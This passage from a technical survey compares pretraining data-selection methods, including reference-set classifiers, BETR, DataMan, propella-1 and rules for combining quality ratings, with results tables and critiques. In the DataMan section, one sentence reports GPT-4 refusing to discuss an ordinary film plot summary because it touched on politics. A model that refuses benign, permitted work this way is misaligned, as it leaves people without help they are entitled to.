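Casual advice is the most common kind of reference text, but worked explanations rank first because the pool has so few of them. A developer who keeps the top 1% gets only worked explanations, and a model trained on them would be poor at predicting the other 90% of the reference texts.

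DSIR uses the same ratio as a sampling weight. In this example, that gives 10% explanations, 60% advice and 30% other text, the same proportions as in the references. Keeping everything above a cut-off instead preserves the pool's proportions among the pages that pass. If the developer kept the top 21%, about 95% of the selection would be casual advice.

Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, and they use any difference that helps separate the two sets. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as the reference, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026) found a similar problem with length. Their classifier gave higher scores to short pages because its reference texts, chatbot answers from the OpenOrca dataset, were shorter than most web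 pages. The bias disappeared only when they trained the classifier against web pages of similar length.

### Better answers, worse predictions

People often justify these classifiers by saying that developers would like to train on the reference texts but don't have enough of them. If so, stricter filtering should produce a model that predicts the reference texts better. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset. They trained a classifier for each of several reference sets, used it to select different fractions of the dataset, and trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens of each selection. Their classifiers used sentence embeddings instead of fastText.

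Stricter filtering raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions with most reference sets, including the OpenHermes and ELI5 mixture. When the reference set was a collection of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy dipped under the strictest filtering, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

Loss on the reference texts did not follow the same pattern. It fell at first as filtering became stricter, then rose again. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a set of knowledge-rich documents, the strictest selections gave a higher loss than no filter at all. If a model learns its training distribution perfectly, its loss on the references is

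loss = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ selection)

H is the entropy of the reference texts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. H stays the same whatever the developer selects, so a rising loss suggests that the selection is moving further from the references. Small models don't learn a distribution perfectly, but the change in direction is hard to explain if the filter works by imitation.

Nait Saada and colleagues explain it with the ratio. The classifier in effect filters the reference set too, because reference texts that resemble ordinary web pages also get low scores. To check this, they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring texts were also closest to the ARC questions in the embedding space. Fine-tuning a larger model on this top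 tenth improved its ARC accuracy, but fine-tuning it on all of KnowledgePile did not.

They then tried CRISP, which, like DSIR, aims to match the reference distribution. Models trained on its selection predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but had lower benchmark accuracy. When the reference set was the ARC training questions, matching the distribution improved both prediction of the reference set and benchmark accuracy. Matching therefore works well if the references are what the developer will test. A broader reference set contains text that doesn't help with the test, and the classifier happens to remove some of it.

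Nait Saada and colleagues report that training on filtered text gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for an unlimited supply of "high-quality" text. The high-quality text was the top 20% of RedPajama, chosen with an OpenOrca classifier. The filtered text was the top 1% of the crawl, chosen with a second classifier that used that top 20% as its reference set. Much of the gap may come from the stricter filtering, which had already raised accuracy in the earlier experiments. A model trained on the first classifier's top 1% would have been a fairer comparison.

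DCLM provides better evidence that filtered web pages can be better training data than text from reputable sources. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the training data with Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the score on 22 tasks from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline.

### Reference sets for other languages

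The method needs no annotator model that judges well in every language, but it does need examples in each one. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, combined five sources for FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered dataset in 20 languages:

- the Aya Collection, 514 million instructions and answers generated from templates
- the Aya Dataset, about 202,000 instructions and answers written by people
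- MMLU, translated by professionals into 14 languages
- OpenAssistant-2, about 14,000 conversations between users and chatbots
- Include, about 23,000 questions from academic and professional exams.

They trained a separate classifier for each language, with up to 80,000 reference texts and an equal number of random web pages. Their best version used embeddings from a multilingual language model and a small neural network, although filtering with fastText also gave better results than using unfiltered text. In Chinese, German and French, models trained on about 20 billion tokens from the top 10% of pages matched the accuracy of a model trained on 119 billion unfiltered tokens. In Arabic and Danish, they had to keep 56% and 65% of pages to have enough text, and the gains were smaller.

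The mixture of all five sources gave the best average rank across the benchmarks. The Aya Collection alone ranked second, although nobody had checked the quality of its samples. OpenAssistant-2 and Include, each used alone, did worse than no filter. OpenAssistant-2 supplied fewer than 2,000 examples per language, and the German part of Include is mostly driving-test questions.

MMLU was both a source of examples for the classifier and one of the benchmarks. Messmer and colleagues removed every English training document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, and their model's MMLU score fell from 34.0% to 32.2%, still above the 30.3% for unfiltered FineWeb. Removing these documents deals with copied questions, but the classifier still selected text that resembles MMLU.

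### Ranking pages by benchmark questions

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for such text. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), works as follows.

1. Take a sample of 10 million web documents and the training questions of the chosen benchmarks, which are separate from the test questions. Run the documents and training questions through an embedding model.
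2. For each question, rank all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is its *best* rank for any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents, run it over the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the tokens.

Because there were more than 14,000 questions, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one of them to reach the top 10%. Using the best rank matters because a page about volcanoes can help with a question about volcanoes even if it is irrelevant to all the others. Scoring documents by their average relevance to all the questions instead lowered mean benchmark accuracy from 62.2% to 58.2%.

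Mizrahi and colleagues also tried DCLM's simpler approach of training a classifier to distinguish benchmark questions from web pages. The classifier was 99.5% accurate but selected worse text than BETR, giving a mean score of 59.7% compared with BETR's 62.3%. This is probably because benchmark questions have such a distinctive format that the classifier can recognise them without learning anything about their content. In BETR, both classes consist of web pages, so the classifier can't rely on the question format.

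The main test covered ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and both ARC sets. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, selected from DCLM's pool after rule-based filtering.

| Selection | Average over the ten | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further filter | 63.3 | 54.6 | 60.5 | 80.7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 80.3 |
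| BETR, targeting the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 83.2 |
| BETR, targeting 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 79.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised HellaSwag and PIQA scores by about 2.5 points each over no filter. Filtering therefore doesn't have to lower scores on such benchmarks, and strict educational filters did so because of what they selected for. In a series of smaller training runs on the same pool, models trained on text chosen by BETR needed 55% as much compute to reach a given average score as models trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier. Leaked answers don't explain the gain, because targeting the test questions instead of the training questions changed the average by only 0.1 points.

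Mizrahi and colleagues also tested each model on the 39 other benchmarks, where the ranking changed. The model that had targeted the ten scored 44.2, behind DCLM's 46.3 and the 46.4 of the model that had targeted the 39. So BETR improved on the ten benchmarks partly by weakening other abilities. The loss was much larger when a model targeted a single benchmark. In shorter training runs, a model that targeted HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU, while one that targeted MMLU scored 53.0%.

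The model that targeted the 39 benchmarks is a better test of general improvement, since none of the ten benchmarks influenced its training data. It still slightly outscored DCLM on those ten. But the two groups contain similar kinds of questions, so this result doesn't tell us much about abilities that neither group covers.

### Quality as fit to a target

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every selection method has a target, even if nobody states it. Developers try a filter, check the benchmark scores and adjust it. Li and colleagues chose DCLM's reference set and 10% cut-off this way. Penedo and colleagues also used benchmark results to choose FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. Their prompt about school teaching helped most on ARC's school science questions, so on this view the prompt partly describes the test, though indirectly.

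Filters that work about equally well can choose mostly different documents, which suggests that quality is not a single property. DCLM's classifier and the BETR version that targeted 39 benchmarks produced nearly equal scores on both groups of benchmarks, yet only 32% of their selections matched. DCLM's classifier and both versions of BETR had 19% of their selected documents in common.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the idea of a single quality scale in another way. They reasoned that clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it might predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by scrambling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. A model trained on text with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% itself, perhaps because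 the middling text was more varied.

A written criterion still has practical advantages. A developer can use it to ask for something that no benchmark measures, and can read the annotator's reasons for a score. The developer can also use the scores to choose examples for a classifier. For example, the reference texts for *MiniCPM4* included web pages that a language model had scored above 4, along with OpenHermes, ELI5 and synthetic textbooks.

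For a general-purpose model, having a broad set of target benchmarks seems to matter most. When Mizrahi and colleagues went from one target benchmark to five, accuracy on the ten held-out benchmarks did not improve, but it then rose steadily as they added the rest of the 39.

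## Rating many properties: which criteria are used and how far they overlap

A single quality score doesn't explain why a page received it. With FineWeb-Edu's prompt, a page that scores 2 could be a rambling school lesson or an excellent analysis of a court ruling, because the analysis covers nothing that schools teach. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives legal analysis as an example of text that contains deep reasoning but isn't designed to teach, so an educational filter may discard it. Such a filter can also keep a page that explains something well but pushes a product, repeats outdated information or prints somebody's home address.

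Multi-criterion rating rates each document separately on every criterion, so a developer can select pages with deep reasoning and little advertising, whether or not they are educational. This helps only if the criteria measure different things and the annotator can judge each one. QuRating used four criteria, and later schemes use as many as 18.

### DataMan: asking GPT-4 what matters

Wettig and colleagues chose QuRating's criteria themselves. Peng and colleagues thought human intuition was too narrow a basis, so they worked out DataMan's criteria with GPT-4's help.

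1. From each source in their corpus, they took the 2% of documents with the highest perplexity and the 2% with the lowest.
2. They showed GPT-4 such documents, along with the perplexity, and asked why it was so high or low.
3. They turned the answers into 13 draft criteria. GPT-4 then helped them to rank, merge and reword these so that a higher score was always better.
4. They added an overall score as a 14th criterion, and 15 subject labels such as medicine, law and coding.

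One document was a table of monthly rainfall with a perplexity of 1.19. GPT-4 attributed this low value to the table's fixed format and repetition. Such answers led to the criteria "structural standardization" and "originality". Given a plot summary of a film about a fugitive 1970s radical, GPT-4 refused to discuss politics. Peng and colleagues list this refusal as an example of how they arrived at the "sensitivity" criterion.

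The procedure finds what makes text easy or hard to predict, which is different from what makes it useful for training. Most of the final criteria also correlate only weakly with perplexity. The case for using them therefore depends on training results.

GPT-4 scored each document from 1 to 5 on all 14 criteria in a single prompt. The rater, trained on these scores, is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2, and it writes out the 14 scores and a subject label. It matched GPT-4's overall score on 81.3% of test documents and agreed on whether the score was at least 3 for 97.5%. The size of its training set is unclear because the paper's main text gives 35,700 documents, while the appendix gives about 357,000 and breaks that number down by source. If the larger figure is correct, GPT-4's judgments cost about 4 cents per document instead of 39.

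Peng and colleagues rated 447 billion tokens of SlimPajama and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from each selection. They tested the models on the same ten tasks as QuRating.

| Selection | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Overall score of 1 | 38.4 |
| Overall score of 2 | 43.4 |
| Overall score of 3 | 44.6 |
| Overall score of 4 | 47.9 |
| Overall score of 5 | 49.1 |
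| Professionalism, the weakest single criterion | 46.9 |
| Style consistency, the strongest single criterion | 48.7 |
| QuRating's educational value | 46.7 |
| Uniform sampling | 44.9 |

The steady rise from 1 to 5 is good evidence that the overall score measures something useful. The comparison with the last two rows is much weaker, because Peng and colleagues probably reused old models or scores. Their averages for uniform sampling and for QuRating's selections match those in Wettig and colleagues' paper to the decimal, which would almost never happen with new training runs.

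The figure for uniform sampling seems too low. About 84% of the pool's documents have an overall score of 4 or 5. Weighting the five models' results by each score's share of the pool gives 47.7, and a uniform sample should score somewhere near that. The reported figure is nearly 3 points lower, which is hard to explain even though a mixture doesn't always perform like the average of its parts. The real gain from selecting documents with a 5 may be 1 or 2 points instead of the 4.2 in the table.

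Selecting by any one of the 13 criteria gave an average score between 46.9 and 48.7, although the criteria cover things as different as grammar, creativity and the handling of sensitive topics. The averages may be close because the criteria mostly remove the same bad pages. Scores differed more on particular tasks. Selecting for creativity gave the best result on common-sense questions (60.6) and selecting for professionalism the worst (54.8), much as QuRating's strict selection for expertise had lowered scores on such questions.

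To test the subject labels, Peng and colleagues trained their best model further on highly rated medical, legal or financial text. Legal text raised the score on MMLU's international law questions from 25.5% to 35.5% but lowered it on professional law from 33.9% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. The medical and financial scores all rose, by 1.6 to 8 points.

### propella-1: 18 properties in one record

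propella-1, released in February 2026 by the German company ellamind, describes a document with named levels instead of numbers. Its levels for reasoning, for example, run from "none" to "analytical". Some of its 18 properties have nothing to do with quality, such as the country a page is about or how quickly its content goes out of date. The instructions run to about 8,000 words and settle many borderline cases. A bare numerical answer to a mathematics problem counts as minimal reasoning, while a solution with intermediate equations counts as analytical.

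Several leading commercial and open models annotated documents in 57 languages according to these instructions. Idahl and colleagues then fine-tuned three small versions of Qwen-3, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to reproduce the annotations. The small models write a record in JSON, a standard format with named fields, so a developer can filter documents much like rows in a database:

```
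reasoning_indicators = "analytical"
AND commercial_bias IN ("none", "minimal")
AND pii_presence = "no_pii"
```

The last field covers personally identifiable information. An article analysing patent law could pass this filter even with the lowest educational value, while a mathematics course full of sales pitches would fail. Many court judgments would also fail because they name private citizens, which the instructions count as personal information. A developer who wants court judgments can see which condition removes them and drop that condition.

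Idahl and colleagues published records for just over 3 billion documents, most of them web pages in European languages other than English. The 4-billion-parameter model processes about 50,000 tokens a second on an H100 chip. At that speed, processing all of FineWeb would take more than 80,000 hours, compared with 6,000 for FineWeb-Edu's rater.

To check the records, they compared the small models' answers with those of Gemini-3-Pro, a large model from Google, on 3,000 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 and the smallest 0.729. The score combines three measures and leaves out one property, a free-text summary:

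score = (11/17) × *κ* + (1/17) × F1 + (5/17) × *J*

- *κ* is the average quadratic weighted kappa for the 11 properties with ordered levels. Kappa is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. A disagreement counts as the square of the number of levels between the two answers, so an error of two levels costs four times as much as an error of one.
- F1 measures agreement on whether the page contains personal information.
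- *J* is the average overlap (labels both models chose divided by labels either chose) for the five properties that allow several labels.

A score of 0.779 therefore doesn't mean that 77.9% of the answers matched. It also doesn't measure whether the properties help to select better training text. Idahl and colleagues had not trained any model on text selected with propella-1 when they released it, and they called doing so the most important next step. They also warn that Gemini and the small models may make the same mistakes.

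Their other evidence does support the complaint about single scores. They examined Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that Nvidia sorted into quality tiers using a group of classifiers. Even its "high" tier contained heavy or pure marketing, padded text and incomplete documents. Training runs are still needed to show whether removing these pages would improve a model.

### The criteria side by side

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, added four criteria to ratings borrowed from QuRating, FineWeb-Edu and other projects, and sought to learn the best weights for combining all the ratings. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, used 11 criteria for a selection method called ODiS. The table groups the criteria by what they measure, though some fit more than one row.

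| Subject | QuRating | DataMan | Meta-rater's additions | ODiS | propella-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and usefulness | Educational value | – | – | Educational value, practical helpfulness | Educational value |
| Reasoning | – | – | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning indicators |
| Knowledge | Facts and trivia | Knowledge novelty | – | Depth, richness, factual accuracy, completeness | – |
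| Difficulty | Required expertise | Professionalism | Professionalism, readability | Comprehension difficulty | Audience level |
| Language and style | Writing style | Accuracy, coherence, creativity, grammatical diversity, consistency of style and of language | – | Coherence, spelling accuracy | Content quality |
| Form and padding | – | Semantic density, topic focus, structural standardization, originality | Cleanliness | Conciseness | Information density, integrity, length, share of real content |
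| Safety and advertising | – | Sensitivity | – | – | Safety, personal information, commercial bias |
| Subject matter, place and time | – | 15 subject labels | – | – | Content type, industry, technical content, region, country, time-sensitivity, summary |
| Everything together | – | Overall score | – | – | – |

Criterion names can be misleading. In DataMan, "accuracy" means correct grammar, spelling and references, and "originality" means a lack of repetition. ODiS is the only scheme in the table with a separate criterion for whether a text is true, but the judge's instructions are to ignore claims it can't assess and look only for obvious errors.

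DataMan has no criterion for teaching value or reasoning, the two properties that Idahl and colleagues most want to keep separate. Its criteria may lean towards language and format because they were derived from perplexity, and both affect how predictable a text is.

### How many different things do they measure?

Researchers usually measure overlap with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one rating that the other accounts for, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 64% for 0.8.

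DataMan's criteria are all positively correlated with one another, generally at less than 0.8, and the overall score correlates strongly with each of the others. He et al. scored 460,000 FineWeb-Edu documents on 11 criteria and found weaker correlations, most of them below 0.5. These figures show moderate overlap at most, although the paper's introduction calls the criteria strongly entangled. The more closely related pairs included depth and richness of knowledge, and richness and completeness.

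Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, measured the overlap between QuRating's criteria in another way. They took 1,000 documents from the highest-rated text on each criterion and had GPT-4o judge their other qualities. GPT-4o found that 94% of the documents selected for writing style were well written, compared with 39% to 51% of those selected for the other three criteria. It found many facts in 89% of the documents selected for facts and trivia, 94% of those selected for required expertise, 97% of those selected for educational value and 63% of those selected for writing style. A developer who selects for any of the three knowledge-related criteria therefore gets mostly documents with many facts, but doesn't reliably get good writing.

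Correlations also depend on how much junk the sample contains. DataMan's examples include a string of random characters that scored 1 on every criterion except sensitivity, where it scored 5. A modest number of such documents can make unrelated criteria look related. Suppose that 92% of documents average 4.3 on two criteria, the other 8% average 2 on both, and the two ratings are unrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The variance due to the gap between the groups is 0.08 × 0.92 × 2.3², or about 0.39, and the variance within the groups is 0.36. The correlation is therefore

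0.39 / (0.39 + 0.36) ≈ 0.52

In this example, the correlation drops to zero after a filter removes the junk. The correlation among pages that pass basic filtering is therefore the useful figure for a developer, who will use the criteria to choose among those pages.

Some overlap comes from the definitions. propella-1's instructions give pages written for search engines as an example of both unacceptable content quality and thin information. They also cap educational value at "minimal" for pages with heavy advertising, unless the page is clearly built to teach. This ties educational value to commercial bias, although Idahl and colleagues argue for separating them. Meta-rater's professionalism criterion refines QuRating's required expertise, and Zhuang and colleagues use both, along with two ratings of educational value.

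### One prompt or several?

An annotator that scores every criterion at once may form a general impression of a page and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlations fit this explanation. DataMan used one prompt for all 14 criteria and had the higher upper limit on correlations, while He and colleagues used a separate prompt for each of their 11 criteria and found mostly weaker correlations. But the two teams also used different criteria and documents, which could explain the gap too. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to have the same annotator score the same documents on the same criteria, once with separate prompts and once with a single prompt.

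Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 3,000 documents on QuRating's four criteria, once with a separate prompt for each criterion and once with all four in a single prompt. With the single prompt, GPT-4 still answered for each criterion in turn before giving an overall verdict. They then compared its answers with those of human annotators.

| Criterion | Correlation with people, separate prompts | Correlation with people, one prompt |
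|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Facts and trivia | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Educational value | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Required expertise | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The single prompt made GPT-4 less accurate on every criterion. With separate prompts, it rated 92% of the documents as requiring considerable expertise, the same share as the human annotators, but with the single prompt it rated only 50% that way. The 92% figure seems very high for a general collection of text, so the annotators may have interpreted the question loosely. GPT-3.5 had the same problem in QuRating. Neither result proves a halo effect, because the judge could have failed to follow the instructions.

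Xu and colleagues also tested whether a combined judgment selects better training text. They asked GPT-4o which of two texts was better on all four criteria, without telling it what to do when the criteria disagreed, and trained a rater on its answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text averaged 47.8 on eight tasks, compared with 47.5 for random selection and 48.1 for QuRating's facts and trivia rating. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, but the combined judgment clearly brought no large benefit.

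propella-1 fills in 18 fields at once and still agrees well with Gemini. There are several possible reasons:

- Idahl and colleagues fine-tuned their models for this one task, whereas GPT-4 was following instructions it had not been trained on.
- Each level has a detailed definition. Untrained models did consistently worse when they received a short version of the instructions, so the detail matters.
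- The annotators were about two years newer than GPT-4.
- Several fields, such as length and country, require little judgment.

Xu and colleagues compared the judge with people, while Idahl and colleagues compared their models with another language model that had also filled in the whole record. If a page's polished style raised its reasoning score from both their models and the other model, agreement would go up, so the agreement score of 0.779 can't rule out a halo effect.

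Separate prompts are practical in any case, because the annotator reads only a sample. By the earlier estimate for FineWeb-Edu, annotating 460,000 pages once takes about 2% of the computation needed to run the rater on the whole pool, so annotating them 11 times would take roughly 21%. The rater can still produce all the ratings in one pass, as QuRating's did.

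## Combining ratings by fixed rules

A document may have ten ratings, but a developer can only keep or discard it. The simplest way to decide is to apply a fixed rule, chosen without training models to find the best weights. The table shows ratings from 0 to 10 for four invented documents on three criteria.

| Document | Educational value | Reasoning | Writing style | Average | Highest | Lowest |
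|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics lesson | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Encyclopaedia article | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 6 | 5 |
| Short story | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 1 |
| Analysis of a court ruling | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6.0 | 8 | 3 |

Four common rules each keep a different set:

- Average (the two documents with the highest average): the physics lesson and the court analysis.
- Maximum (the two documents with the highest single rating): the short story and the physics lesson.
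- Intersection (at least 5 on every criterion): only the encyclopaedia article.
- Union (the best document on each criterion): the physics lesson, the court analysis and the short story.

With an average, a high rating on one criterion can offset a low rating on another, so the lesson passes despite its stiff prose. An intersection requires every rating to meet its cut-off, and exceeding a cut-off doesn't help, so the article passes without a rating above 6. With a maximum or a union, one high enough rating is sufficient, however low the others are. These two rules are the same if every criterion has the same cut-off, because the highest rating passes exactly when at least one rating does.

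The rules also keep different amounts of text. Suppose that three ratings are independent and each cut-off passes 10% of the pool. An intersection then keeps 0.1³, or 0.1%, and a union keeps 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. To keep 10% of the pool, the developer would have to pass the top 46% on each criterion with an intersection, but only the top 3.5% with a union. At equal size, an intersection removes documents that score low on any criterion, while a union keeps documents that score very high on at least one.

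### Nemotron-CC: the highest of three ranks

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard about 90% of their input, which leaves too little text for the longest training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, used a maximum to find more good text for Nvidia's dataset of that name:

1. They trained two raters on the 460,000 pages that Hugging Face had sampled for FineWeb-Edu. One learned from scores by Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and the other from scores by Nvidia's Nemotron-340B. DCLM's fastText classifier was the third member of the group.
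2. For each classifier, they ranked all documents and divided them into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 (worst) to 19 (best).
3. They gave each document the highest of its three group numbers.
4. To find out what each number was worth, they took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from documents with that number.
5. They used the results to sort the 20 numbers into five quality levels.

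| Level | Group numbers | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% |

The rule uses ranks, so a classifier that tends to give high scores can't dominate the others. In the tests, documents numbered 19 were far better for training than any others, while those numbered 12 to 18 were about equally useful.

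If the three classifiers agreed perfectly, 5% of documents would be numbered 19. If they were independent, 14% would be (1 − 0.95³). The actual figure of 12.6% is a share of tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the classifiers agree on few of the best documents.

Su and colleagues found support for this when they ran DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's original rater on one snapshot of the crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one of the two rated as high quality, both chose 10.1%, FineWeb-Edu's rater alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's classifier alone chose 54.4%. Taking the intersection would therefore have discarded about nine-tenths of the documents in the union. Su and colleagues left FineWeb-Edu's original rater out of their final group for licensing reasons, because it was trained on Llama 3's scores.

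Merging two such selections helps only if both contain good text. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, made multilingual versions of the same two filters and trained models with 1 billion parameters on the top 10% of pages from each. Neither filter was clearly better. With one embedding model, FineWeb-Edu's version averaged 41.4% on benchmarks and DCLM's averaged 40.9%, while with another they averaged 41.1% and 41.5%.

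Su and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion parameters on the text that each classifier rated high. The last column below leaves out Social IQA, a test about how people react in everyday situations.

| Classifier | Text rated high | MMLU | Average over nine other benchmarks | The same without Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's rater | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM's classifier | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
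| Rater trained on Mixtral's scores | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Rater trained on Nemotron's scores | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Maximum of DCLM's classifier and the two new raters | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The maximum has the best average over all nine benchmarks, but Social IQA distorts the comparison. The models trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier and by the Nemotron rater scored about 34% on it, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while the other three scored about 46%. The low scores look more like a fault in the evaluation than an effect of the training text, because a model trained on DCLM's own dataset scored 45.6%. Without Social IQA, DCLM's classifier is slightly ahead of the maximum.

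Taking the maximum did not clearly select better text than the best single classifier, but it selected more than twice as much text of similar quality. The smaller selections also repeated more often during these 1-trillion-token runs, which may have worsened their results.

A high rating can also override other filters. Su and colleagues found that their rule-based filters removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's rater scored as high quality. Exempting that text from the filters raised MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5%, so they applied the filters only to lower-rated text.

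The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. In training runs of 1 trillion tokens, it did about as well as DCLM-Baseline while containing four times as many distinct tokens of original text.

| Web data in the 1-trillion-token run | MMLU | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, complete | 53.0 | 57.8 |
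| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Nearly half of the subset's 1.1 trillion tokens are synthetic, made by rephrasing pages as questions and answers, so the classifiers don't account for all of its lead.

Su and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7% across ten benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. MMLU accounts for almost the entire difference (70.3% against 65.3%), and both models average 64.1% on the other nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that the dataset suits very long training runs. It provides little evidence about the maximum rule, because the two models differ in much more than how their developers combined classifiers.

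### Comparing AND and OR

At IBM, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, compared several rules while holding the amount of text roughly constant. They started with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and adjusted the cut-offs so that each rule kept at least 10 trillion. The rules combined three checks:

- Classifiers: DCLM's fastText classifier and a new one trained mostly to recognise Cosmopedia's synthetic text.
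- Readability: the number of words plus the number of words with at most three letters, divided by the number of sentences. A high result means the text is hard to read.
- Token ratio: the number of tokens per character, which is unusually high or low for many garbled pages.

The limits for readability and token ratio were looser for pages about science, education, technology and health, which are often harder to read without being worse. For each rule, Emami Gohari and colleagues trained three models with 1.4 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 35 billion tokens. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three models.

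| A page must pass | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No filter | 50.74 ± 0.39 |
| Either classifier, or both readability and token ratio | 51.06 ± 0.11 |
| Either classifier, readability and token ratio | 51.18 ± 0.53 |
| Any two of: either classifier, readability, token ratio | 51.19 ± 0.17 |
| Both classifiers, and readability or token ratio | 51.29 ± 0.05 |
| Either classifier, and readability or token ratio | 51.66 ± 0.19 |

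The best-scoring rule requires approval from a classifier but allows one failure on the surface checks. Its lead is small, and the other four rules scored too close together to rank. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens scored 63.09 with this rule, 62.65 with the rule that requires all three checks, and 61.05 with no filter. Emami Gohari and colleagues chose the all-three rule for this comparison as the second-best, although two others had scored slightly higher in the smaller test.

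These results don't show that several filters are better than one. The readability filter alone raised the average by 1.26 points on eight of the benchmarks, while the best combination raised it by 0.92 on all 11. The gains aren't directly comparable because the benchmark sets differ, but a single good filter could be nearly as useful as a combination. In longer runs of 350 billion tokens, the finished 9.8-trillion-token dataset scored 58.4, compared with 56.3 for FineWeb and 61.4 for DCLM-Baseline. DCLM's single classifier produced better training text but kept far less of it.

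### High averages and minimum scores

Tencent used a plain average of quality ratings to choose text for its 2-billion-parameter language model, according to *Youtu-LLM* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rated samples on ten quality criteria. People checked random samples from every batch, and the developers accepted a batch only if more than 95% of the labels matched. They used the resulting set of about 600,000 examples to train a 1.7-billion-parameter rater, then kept text with an average above 8.5.

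On a ten-point scale, a page that scored 5 on one criterion would still pass if it averaged 9 on the other nine. But a passing page must lose fewer than 15 points across all ten criteria, so the rule resembles an intersection in leaving little room for weaknesses.

The cut-off was also probably less strict than it sounds. Tencent started with more than 10 trillion tokens and kept 8.7 trillion after filtering and removing duplicates, so the rater must have given high scores to a large part of the text. In a small experiment, 80 billion selected tokens gave better results than 100 billion unfiltered ones in half as many training steps. This supports filtering, but it doesn't show that averaging ten criteria works better than using one, because the experiment didn't compare them.

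Averages are riskier when one failure makes a document useless. A maths solution with the wrong answer could score 1 out of 5 for correctness but 5 on five other criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and still average 4.3. *OmniEdu* (2026), which describes open models for learning and teaching, uses an intersection to exclude such examples. Each example must score at least 3 on every applicable criterion and at least 4 on critical ones such as correctness. This left 121,318 examples. Such strict filtering is easier with a small specialised dataset than with trillions of tokens of web text.

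### FIRE: win rates and less weight for repetition

Ratings need a common scale before anyone can average them sensibly. QuRating gave its criteria the same spread, but the top tenth for educational value may still be far more useful for training than the top tenth for writing style. In *FIRE*, Xu and colleagues measured this difference:

1. Sort the pool by one criterion and divide it into intervals by rank.
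2. Draw documents from each interval and have GPT-4o compare them with random documents from the pool. GPT-4o has to choose the text with the more informative signal for pre-training, much as in Ask-LLM's prompt.
3. Calculate each interval's win rate, the share of comparisons that its documents win.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the win rates. For any document, the curve turns its rank into an aligned rating, an estimate of how often such a document would beat a random one.

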